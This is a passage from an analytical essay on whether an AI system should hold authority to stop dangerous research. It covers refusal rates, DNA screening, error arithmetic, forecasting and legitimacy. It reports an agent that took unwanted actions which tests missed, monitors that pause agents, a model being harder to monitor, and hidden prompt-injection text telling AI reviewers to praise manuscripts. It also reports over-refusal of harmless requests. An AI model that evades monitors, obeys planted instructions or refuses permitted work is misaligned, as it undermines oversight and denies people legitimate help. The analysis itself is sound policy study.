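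The public version of GPT-6 Astra has a similar boundary. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, it reviews and repairs code but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that a flaw can be used in an attack. Before the release, OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear directly related to security. Accounts that the company considers higher risk face broader refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better than its predecessor at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gives no rate.

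Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get past its safeguards in a security test, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). A high refusal rate is good in this test, but it does not measure how often Astra will refuse requests from honest users.

The best-documented complaint comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. Staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face complains that the attacker was under no such restriction, though it says it does not oppose safeguards on hosted models. It names no provider,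 but Forlini identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's.

### Trusted access

Developers respond to such complaints by exempting people they trust. Anthropic vets some users by hand, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and protects its information. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply through separate verification programmes. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", but the programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. An independent biologist with a good project may therefore have nowhere to apply.

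An exemption may also achieve less than its holder expects. OpenAI tested how often its models answered requests for advanced security work. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of them, and the version for approved defenders in Daybreak Blue answered 2 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Daybreak Red model, answered 95 per cent. Blue's rate stayed low because it removes the filters around the model but not the model's training to refuse such requests, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains. Blue may still help a lot with ordinary defensive work, which this test did not cover.

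Trusted access is the closest thing to an appeal. But the company that wrote the rule also decides on the application, and it considers whether to trust the user, not whether a particular refusal was right.

### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order use software that compares each requested sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and genes for toxins, and holds any order that matches closely. A trained employee then checks whether the sequence is dangerous, since dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. The employee also considers who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The company either approves the order, or refuses it and may tell the authorities. A customer can answer the company's questions or try another supplier, but usually has no outside body to appeal to.

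Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders using a common protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which they founded in 2009. They publish no common error rate. One would be hard to define, because it is unclear whether to count a flag as an error when it correctly identifies a toxin gene in a harmless order from a legitimate laboratory.

Governments have mostly relied on guidance and funding conditions. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump's order of May 2025, which also suspended gain-of-function funding, told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would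 make screening compulsory across the EU. At the start of 2026, none of the three had a general law in force requiring every supplier to screen every order. The European proposal was still pending, so this may since have changed.

These databases list known dangers. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so a person would first have to decide which orders count as a step towards one.

A general-purpose AI model could in principle assess an unfamiliar sequence, but results so far are poor. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude models screened a mixture of toxins and harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 per cent of the toxins, but also with 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 did better, refusing 76 per cent of the toxins and 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 objected to one harmless sequence and no toxins. When a model refuses a toxin, it has declined to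 assess the sequence rather than found it dangerous. If a supplier used Sonnet 5 this way and held every order it refused, staff would have to check 38 of every 100 harmless orders by hand.

### Monitors that interrupt AI agents

An AI agent can work for hours on a series of steps that each look harmless, so checking one request at a time isn't enough. OpenAI learnt this when a model it had trained for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use. Earlier tests had missed these actions, and the company paused access to the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitor the company then built, which reviews the whole course of a session for signs that the agent is crossing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

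OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers with Astra. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action. But when another company's software runs Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI says the task simply stops. A false alarm may therefore delay the work by a minute if someone is at the keyboard, or by a whole night if nobody is.

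OpenAI says the most serious alerts inside the company go to staff, who are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default for an agent that may be breaking into something, because the work can usually resume and the break-in may be impossible to undo.

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. It calls the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. When staff replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and OpenAI rated the misses itself. The error rate may also change with each new model, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than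 its predecessor.

Letting the user continue is the quickest way to appeal a stop in any of these cases, but users may do so too readily because they want the task finished. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments even though they had no such task waiting.

### Single acts and whole technologies

| Automatic stop | Trigger | Who writes the rule | How long it lasts | Who can appeal | Known error rate |
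|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market circuit breaker | S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20% in a day | Exchanges and FINRA, with SEC approval | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Nobody | One day of unjustified halts (1997), one arguable miss (2010) |
| Reactor shutdown | Sensor readings cross a limit | Plant owner, with the regulator's approval | Until operators restart it | Nobody during the shutdown | Under one unplanned shutdown a year per US reactor, from all causes |
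| AI refusal | A request or answer that the model or classifier treats as dangerous | Developer | One request | No outside body; some users can apply for trusted access | 1.5 to 26% of chemistry questions in *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| DNA order screening | A match with a listed pathogen or toxin | Suppliers, partly following government guidance | Until an employee decides | The customer can answer questions | No common published rate |
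| Agent monitor | Signs that an agent is crossing a limit | Developer | Until the user continues, or the task ends | The user, in some products | Not published |

In every row, a machine applies a rule that people made, one case at a time. Shutting down a reactor or holding a DNA order doesn't decide whether nuclear power or genetics as a whole should continue. An AI system deciding whether to stop all work on mirror bacteria would have to estimate what an organism that doesn't yet exist would do, then weigh that against the value of undiscovered drugs. A good record at stopping single acts is weak evidence that a system could make that judgment.

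Fable 5's original biology filter is only an apparent exception. It blocked nearly a whole science because people at Anthropic decided it should. They had their reasons before the classifier received any questions, and the classifier only had to recognise biology.

### Can refusals delay a field?

Many small refusals could in principle delay a field, because researchers increasingly use AI models to run long chains of tasks. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step ends the chain, instead of making the result slightly worse. If each step of a harmless ten-step project had a 1.5 per cent chance of a false refusal, about 14 per cent of such projects would fail. At 6.6 per cent, the more exact figure for Opus 4.8 and the harmless sequences, about half would fail. These estimates assume that refusals are independent, but in practice they cluster by subject, so a project on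 snake venom might meet one at every step and a project on plant growth might never meet one.

There is little evidence that this has slowed a whole field. The strongest example is Fable 5, which professional biologists still could not use for much of their work two months after its launch. But they could use the weaker model it diverted them to, or another company's, so they lost only the difference between those models and Fable 5. Hugging Face's staff found a substitute during an emergency and finished their analysis within hours. None of these sources counts experiments that researchers postponed or gave up. A useful study would compare how long similar laboratories with and without trusted access take to do the same work.

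As with the computing allocator, the effect would be much larger if researchers had no alternative. That could happen if one model were far more capable than the rest, or if every leading developer used the same filter.

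## How often would it be wrong, and what would mistakes cost?

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the user usually loses a few minutes. If an AI judge wrongly stops a research project, people may miss out on a drug or a new source of energy and never find out. How often this would happen depends on the judge's accuracy and on how rare dangerous projects are.

### When danger is rare

Suppose an AI system reviews 10,000 projects, of which 10 are dangerous, and suspends 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the safe ones. Most people would call such a system accurate, but it would suspend 9 dangerous projects and about 100 safe ones, so more than nine in ten of its suspensions would be mistakes.

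Most flags would be false because safe projects outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them adds up. Perfect detection would raise the share of flagged projects that are dangerous from 8 per cent to only 9 per cent. Cutting the false-flag rate among safe projects from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 47 per cent. The actual false-flag rate may be higher than 1 per cent, as it was when Anthropic's classifiers screened chemistry questions.

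The result also depends on how many projects are dangerous, which nobody knows. If only 1 of the 10,000 is dangerous, less than 1 per cent of flags would be correct, compared with nearly half if 100 are dangerous.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

An 8 per cent chance of disaster may be more than enough reason to stop a project, depending on what the stop costs. Let p be the chance that the project is dangerous, B the benefit people lose if they stop a safe one, and H the net harm they avert if they stop a dangerous one. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because it is a mistake only when the project is safe. Proceeding has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping is therefore better when

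p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

If H is 1,000, a short stay with a loss of B = 1 is justified when p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A permanent ban with a loss of B = 200 is justified only when p is above 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent. A p of 8 per cent is far above the threshold for the stay but below the threshold for the ban. The thresholds differ because the loss from a mistaken ban is 200 times the loss from a mistaken stay, even though the evidence against the project is the same.

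The table shows the difference across all 10,000 projects, using the same figures, rounded. It assumes that inspectors use each stay to find out whether the project is dangerous.

| Policy | Benefit lost | Harm suffered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything proceed | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ban every flagged project | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Stay and inspect every project | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
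| Stay and inspect flagged projects only | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Banning everything the system flags is twice as bad as having no system at all. Inspecting every project is no better than inspecting none. The system earns its keep by telling inspectors where to look, which cuts the total cost by almost nine tenths. (The table leaves out the inspectors' wages, which would make inspecting all 10,000 look even worse.)

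The stay does so well partly because the example assumes that inspectors are always right. If they recognised only half of the dangerous projects, a stay would avert 500 on average instead of 1,000, and the threshold would rise to about 0.2 per cent, so an 8 per cent risk would still justify it. But if inspectors could learn nothing in 60 days, the stay would only delay the danger by 60 days and would avert almost nothing. Mirror bacteria may be close to that case, because a laboratory visit would not show how such an organism would spread.

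H, the harm a ban averts, also depends on what other laboratories do. If there's a 90 per cent chance that a rival would do the same dangerous work anyway, stopping one laboratory averts a harm of only 100 on average, and a ban is justified only if the chance of danger is above 67 per cent. A judge that ignored rivals would therefore ban too often.

The choice of H matters most when the danger is extreme. Suppose somebody argues that a dangerous project could kill billions of people, and raises H from 1,000 to 3 million. The threshold for a ban falls below 0.007 per cent. But the projects that the system has cleared still have about a 0.01 per cent chance of being dangerous, because one dangerous project was missed among nearly 9,900, so the rule would now ban them too. A large enough harm does justify precautions against tiny risks, but whoever sets H can therefore justify almost any ban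 without new evidence about the project. An AI judge should have to publish its estimates of p, B and H separately, so that critics can tell which one determined a decision.

### How strict should the judge be?

Drug regulators face the same trade-off. Rejecting a drug that works resembles a false suspension, and approving one that doesn't resembles a missed danger. Clinical trials conventionally limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5 per cent, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would do patients the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the convention. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the convention was slightly too lax.

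In the working paper behind that article, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) rated harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They put the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient, based on American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug equal to the severity of the disease given the treatments already available, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted harm during the trial, when some volunteers may be taking a useless drug and everyone else may be waiting for a good one. They then chose the number of patients and the strictness of the test that together minimised the expected harm.

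Their figures fit the stopping rule, with B as the severity of the disease and H as 0.07. A regulator should therefore reject a pancreatic cancer drug only if the chance that it is useless exceeds 0.71/0.78, or 91 per cent. For prostate cancer the threshold is about 42 per cent. So no single error rate can be right for every disease or every technology. An AI judge should be slower to stop research on an untreatable disease than research on a slightly better shampoo. The 2.5 per cent convention is a warning against borrowing a rate from another field, because according to Montazerhodjat and Lo it came to medicine from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less harm.

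Drug approval is a much easier problem than deciding whether to suspend a dangerous technology. By one calculation, the best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients in each of two groups, and no one can run a trial like that on a pandemic. A dying patient who accepts a risky drug also bears most of the risk personally, while a dangerous virus mostly harms people who never agreed to the risk.

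The calculation also starts from even odds that the drug works, and even odds are the wrong starting estimate for a rare danger. Regulators have better ways to choose one. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of the way the American regulator's draft describes the starting estimate, as information from before the study rather than a subjective belief. Little such information exists for a technology with no precedent, so the starting estimate would mostly be somebody's belief.

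### Does waiting teach people anything?

Suspending a technology is useful if people learn something during the suspension. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how slowly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology if people learn about its dangers over time. In their example, an imaginary planner who wants the best outcome for society decides how quickly to adopt AI.

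In their illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will prove disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. It causes damage worth between one and five times the output of each industry using the technology, and half of those industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous. By their formula for updating beliefs, it falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

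The planner should therefore start slowly and speed up later. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, only about 3 per cent of industries should be using it after 20 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes nearly 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement can call for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if people misuse it, and a few decades of delay sacrifice relatively little when output will grow quickly for centuries. This result holds only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

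The obvious criticism of the model is that it assumes people learn whether the technology is dangerous at the same rate whether one industry uses it or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman find this reasonable, because people can notice many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. But if people learn mainly through use, they would learn little from a long wait, and an early trial in a few industries would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this possibility, and also that faster adoption can be right if other rules prevent misuse.

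The numbers are also uncertain. The 20 per cent is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, because the model also covers lesser disasters. The mathematics works only if the technology's growth stays below the 4 per cent rate at which the planner discounts the future, so the model cannot represent the explosive progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Acemoglu and Lensman call it a first attempt and urge caution, and it would be a mistake to treat 60 years as a recommendation.

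Acemoglu and Lensman's treatment of regulation is probably more useful. In their model, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax cannot always fix this, because the industries that would do the most harm may be the most eager to adopt it. They show that it helps to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while letting the others use it. An AI judge could do the same by stopping particular uses instead of the whole technology.

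### How well does AI forecast?

All of these calculations require a value for p. AI systems have recently become very good at estimating probabilities, at least for questions whose answers will soon be known.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI forecasters with a team of professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, they trailed by 0.26 points, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Picking the right bots also mattered, because a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points.

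On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions covered about four months and included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares tournament wins like this to exhibition matches.

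ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing current AI systems with people who last made predictions for the test two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it isn't neutral, but the institute accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

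ForecastBench's questions about one-off events come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on the list had improved on that price. None had, after allowing for the number of comparisons, and 442 had done worse. So a good score on these questions may mostly show that a forecaster sensibly stayed close to the market price, and there may be no such price for questions about a new kind of organism.

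AI also does well on some estimates of risk. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of experts simulated by language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks. Their estimates were off by an average of about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. But the panels could see how other agents had done, and a computer could check the answers. An AI judging dangerous technologies would rarely have either advantage.

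### Why catastrophes are different

Deciding whether to veto a project requires comparing what will happen if it goes ahead with what will happen if it stops, and people will only ever observe one of the two. This is harder than answering most questions in forecasting tournaments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test about a year earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Researchers now study the problem with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

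AI forecasters have also not existed long enough for anyone to test their predictions about the next decade. Developers improve them by running them repeatedly on past questions with known answers, which they cannot do for human extinction because it has never happened. Forecasts about AI have been particularly poor. Astral Codex Ten describes a series of forecasts that underestimated progress, including one from summer 2026 in which the best human and AI forecasters saw only a 5 per cent chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, that year. A judge that underestimated progress in the same way would tend to let dangerous AI models through.

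The usual scoring methods also barely penalise mistakes about rare events. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a system forecasts a 0.1 per cent chance for each of a large set of events that really have a 1 per cent chance. It has underestimated the risk tenfold, but its average score is less than 0.0001 worse than if it had forecast 1 per cent. It could rank first on a leaderboard and still be useless for deciding whether a risk is above the threshold for a stay.

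Greater general ability can make some forecasts worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked roughly 30 language models to give ranges of likely values instead of yes-or-no answers. In a strategy game, more capable models did better on the shortest-range forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy, where 1 would mean every stronger model beat every weaker one. On the longest-range forecasts the correlation was −0.42, so stronger models tended to do worse.

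Stronger models did worse than weaker ones when growth sped up and then suddenly stopped or reversed. In simulated epidemics, they identified the exponential rise but extended it too far, missing the point at which public health measures would end it. When cases grew in a straight line before the drop, the stronger models did better again. Merrill and colleagues also found that stronger models did worse on American measles records from 1928 to 1962, at horizons of 12 weeks or more. Telling the models what the data described fixed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it followed the trend anyway and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

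Most of these tests gave the models unlabelled numbers and little time to reason, but the reversal on the game questions was stronger among models that reasoned at length. An AI judge with this weakness could overestimate how far a new pathogen or computer worm would spread and order false suspensions. It could also overestimate the benefits of a fast-growing technology and wrongly allow it. The stronger models did better on yes-or-no scores for the same game, which hid the fault. ForecastBench was due to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

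### People disagree too

Human experts are not a reliable standard for checking an AI system's judgments. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 (Karger et al., *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For extinction through an engineered pathogen, the figures were 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

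Differences this large can determine whether research is suspended. If the threshold for suspending a line of pathogen research were 0.1 per cent, the experts' estimate would be ten times the threshold and the superforecasters' a tenth of it. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading each other, but their estimates hardly changed. The experts may have overrated the danger they had chosen to study, or the superforecasters may have relied too heavily on past frequencies, which are of little use for events that have never happened. Better reasoning might help an AI choose between the estimates, but the AI would have the same thin evidence, and much of its training data would consist of the same people's arguments.

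### Nobody sees what a stopped project would have done

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. An AI with authority to stop technologies would find out slowly, because people can't see whether a technology would have caused harm while it is stopped, as with the virus research halted in 2014.

Suppose the system flags 109 of the 10,000 projects and bans them all, and then one of the projects it cleared causes a disaster. There may have been 10 dangerous projects, of which the system caught 9. Or there may have been only one, which it missed, and all 109 bans were mistakes. The system is very useful in the first case and worthless in the second, but people would see the same record in both.

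Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a jailed one would have. Researchers can partly overcome this because courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient. Lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would have jailed, so researchers can see whether such people commit crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) and estimated that an algorithm could have reduced crime among defendants awaiting trial in New York by up to a quarter without jailing more people.

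If one country bans a technology and another allows it, the second country's experience is evidence about whether the ban was a mistake. This comparison works for a drug or a crop, but not for a pathogen that crosses borders, because the country that allows it would be putting everyone at risk. The standard way to learn what blocked projects would have done is to let a few flagged projects, chosen at random, go ahead, but this has the same drawback.

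Inspection during a stay is much safer, since it can show whether a project is dangerous before anyone releases anything. It covers only flagged projects, so people would also need to audit some of the projects that the system cleared. But dangerous projects are so rare that people would learn slowly from these audits. If inspectors picked 500 of the cleared projects at random, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including the one that the system missed.

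Nearly all the visible mistakes would be dangers the system missed, so its operators would tend to make it stricter after every accident and rarely have a reason to relax it. If they also trained new versions on its past decisions, counting every stopped project as dangerous, the training would reinforce its mistakes.

### Applicants who adapt

The 90 per cent detection rate applies to dangerous projects like those used to test the system, but applicants will learn what gets through. If a dangerous project has a 10 per cent chance of passing and the applicant can submit ten rewritten versions, it has about a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once, provided the attempts are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, but applicants could also practise on a copy of the system or on a similar model.

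Researchers have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 scientific manuscripts with instructions hidden in white or tiny text, telling any AI that read them to give a good review. DNA screening software can also be fooled. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that the software missed many known toxins they had redesigned with AI. After the software's makers updated it, the best-designed tests still let through about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

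Manipulation can also cause false suspensions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that fabricated evidence on the open web can mislead AI forecasters. A company could therefore plant alarming reports about a rival's product to get it suspended. Restricting the system to vetted sources would reduce this risk but delay its detection of real dangers. The survey adds that when an AI can act on its forecasts, a forecasting error can lead directly to an unnecessary action. For an AI with veto power, that action would be a false suspension.

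Honest applicants would adapt as well. If the word "virulence" tends to trigger a stay, virologists will use another word, which will make their applications less informative to human readers too. The system would gradually lose accuracy on the projects where people most want its assessment. If detection fell from 90 to 50 per cent, it would miss five dangers instead of one, and the total cost of the stay-and-inspect policy would rise from 1,100 to 5,100.

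### Reviewers who defer

The stay costs little in these examples because inspectors release the safe projects afterwards. If they confirmed every flag, each stay would become a ban, and the total cost would rise to about 21,000. Wrongly upholding more than about 44 of the 100 false flags would be enough to make the system cost more than having no system.

One experiment gives some reason to worry that people would miss an AI system's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer gave no alert for an event, those students noticed it only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the computer. When it gave a wrong instruction to act, about two thirds followed it, even though other instruments that they knew were reliable contradicted it.

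Professionals also follow wrong advice from machines. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. If inspectors were misled as often as the most experienced radiologists, they would uphold about 54 of the 100 false flags, well past the break-even point. The comparison is rough, since rating a scan in minutes is very different from examining a laboratory for 60 days. But an inspector who cannot settle the question from the evidence will have little to go on except the machine's assessment.

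People don't always defer to AI. In a later experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and its help did not make them more accurate on average. Reviewers of a veto system might also grow tired of false alarms, since more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. This may partly explain why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments. Each correct flag that inspectors dismissed would cost 1,000, as much as five mistaken bans.

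An agency could check for both faults by secretly adding projects it already understands to the inspectors' work, some of them safe but wrongly flagged and others dangerous. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray scans of real luggage. It would also help if inspectors wrote down their own view before seeing the machine's assessment, because afterwards it is hard for anyone, including the inspectors, to tell how much the assessment influenced them.

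## Would its decisions be legitimate?

Even if the inspectors quickly release most of the harmless projects that the AI judge stops, the people running those projects can still ask why a machine gets to stop them at all. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about kings, experts and parliaments, but much of what they wrote also applies to a veto delegated to an AI.

### Authority as a service

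The best argument for obeying such a system comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who defended a "service conception" of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by obeying it than by following their own judgement. For example, a diver has good reason to surface safely, and is more likely to do so by obeying an experienced supervisor on deck.

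Biologists already have a strong reason not to start a pandemic, and obeying an AI judge could help them act on it. Suppose the judge and the laboratories' own safety committees each assess whether 400 research plans are dangerous, and inspectors later establish that the judge assessed 380 correctly and the committees 300. Laboratories that want to avoid disaster would then do better to obey the judge, even if nobody voted for it or understands how it works. If they obeyed only when they agreed, they would be following their own judgement again and would make 100 mistakes instead of 20.

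On Raz's account, an authority can bind some people and not others. He gave the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety because she knows more than the officials do. By the same reasoning, the leading expert on mirror-image ribosomes might have no duty to obey the AI judge, even though she is the person it may need to stop. A possible answer is that someone who has spent ten years on a project may judge it less well than she judges other people's.

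The track record is a harder problem. People can compile one for decisions about DNA orders, because staff can usually find out what a sequence does, but not for decisions about mirror bacteria, because nobody sees what a stopped project would have done. So Raz's argument gives an AI judge a fair claim to authority over familiar dangers but a weak one over unprecedented dangers, which worry its supporters most.

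### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund coined the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know best have a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know more than others about what a government should do. But he thinks that power over others needs a justification every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A biologist who thinks the warnings about mirror life are exaggerated is unlikely to accept an AI judge on the grounds that it agrees with the people who wrote those warnings.

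Estlund himself supplies the best reply. In his example, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash. Refusing would be wrong, and Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal does not free the passenger from the attendant's authority. Similarly, staff who hear that their freezer may contain a pandemic strain would be wrong to insist on continuing their work that afternoon. This is a good argument for a temporary stay in an emergency, but a poor one for banning a whole line of research, since there is time to ask a parliament about a ban.

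In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against "guardianship", Plato's proposal for rule by a minority chosen for its superior knowledge and virtue. Dahl said that no group had shown it could meet that standard. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) points out that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. The case against guardianship would then need another basis.

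Dahl held that governing takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Estimating the chance that a project is dangerous is a technical task, but deciding how much a new cancer drug is worth compared with a small risk to everyone is partly a moral question. A machine's skill at estimating probabilities gives it no special authority to answer that question. An elected body could decide how to value the harms and benefits and leave the estimates to the machine.

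Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice can still leave the hospital. A university whose biosafety board can override the AI judge has delegated the decision, whereas people living under Goertzel's AI nanny would have given up control for 200 years.

### Reasons people can follow

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. On fundamental matters, officials therefore owe citizens reasons that they can follow and assess. An AI judge that orders a laboratory to stop and cites only a danger score of 0.93 has not given the staff such reasons.

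Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. A decision is opaque when people can't see how a system reached it, which better tools or less secrecy could fix. It is incomprehensible when people couldn't follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it. His example of opacity is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and let it inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks the ruling acknowledged the problem without solving it.

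An AI system that can stop dangerous research has a further reason for secrecy, since explaining its decision may teach someone how to do the dangerous work. A few reviewers with security clearance could read the full reasons while everyone else got an outline. This would work reasonably well for a single laboratory, which would at least know that some humans had understood the decision. But if the system stopped a whole field, scientists everywhere would have to trust the reviewers without seeing the full reasons themselves.

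Defenders of an AI judge can reply that Rawls's test applies to the constitution and other basic questions, not to every decision under it. Few people can follow the statistics of a drug trial, but most can understand why a country has a drug regulator. Similarly, a law could set out in plain language what the AI judge may stop, for how long, and how to appeal. This reply works only if somebody can check individual decisions on the public's behalf. That is realistic for a system somewhat better than human experts, but not for one whose reasoning no human can follow.

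John Danaher worries more about gradual change. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people take part in them and understand them. Relying on algorithms reduces participation and understanding, so legitimacy can decline even while results improve. This can happen without anyone giving a machine formal power. A research funder might adopt an AI adviser, stop reading applications because the adviser is usually right, and eventually have no staff who could assess them. Danaher considers several remedies, including human review and enhancing people's abilities, but doubts that they are enough.

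The public already takes little part in these decisions. Scientists settled the Asilomar rules largely among themselves, and the White House imposed the 2014 pause. An AI judge that had to publish its reasons and answer comments might give outsiders more influence than they had in either case. Danaher's concern about understanding is harder to answer, because people who stop practising a skill tend to lose it.

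### The kindly master

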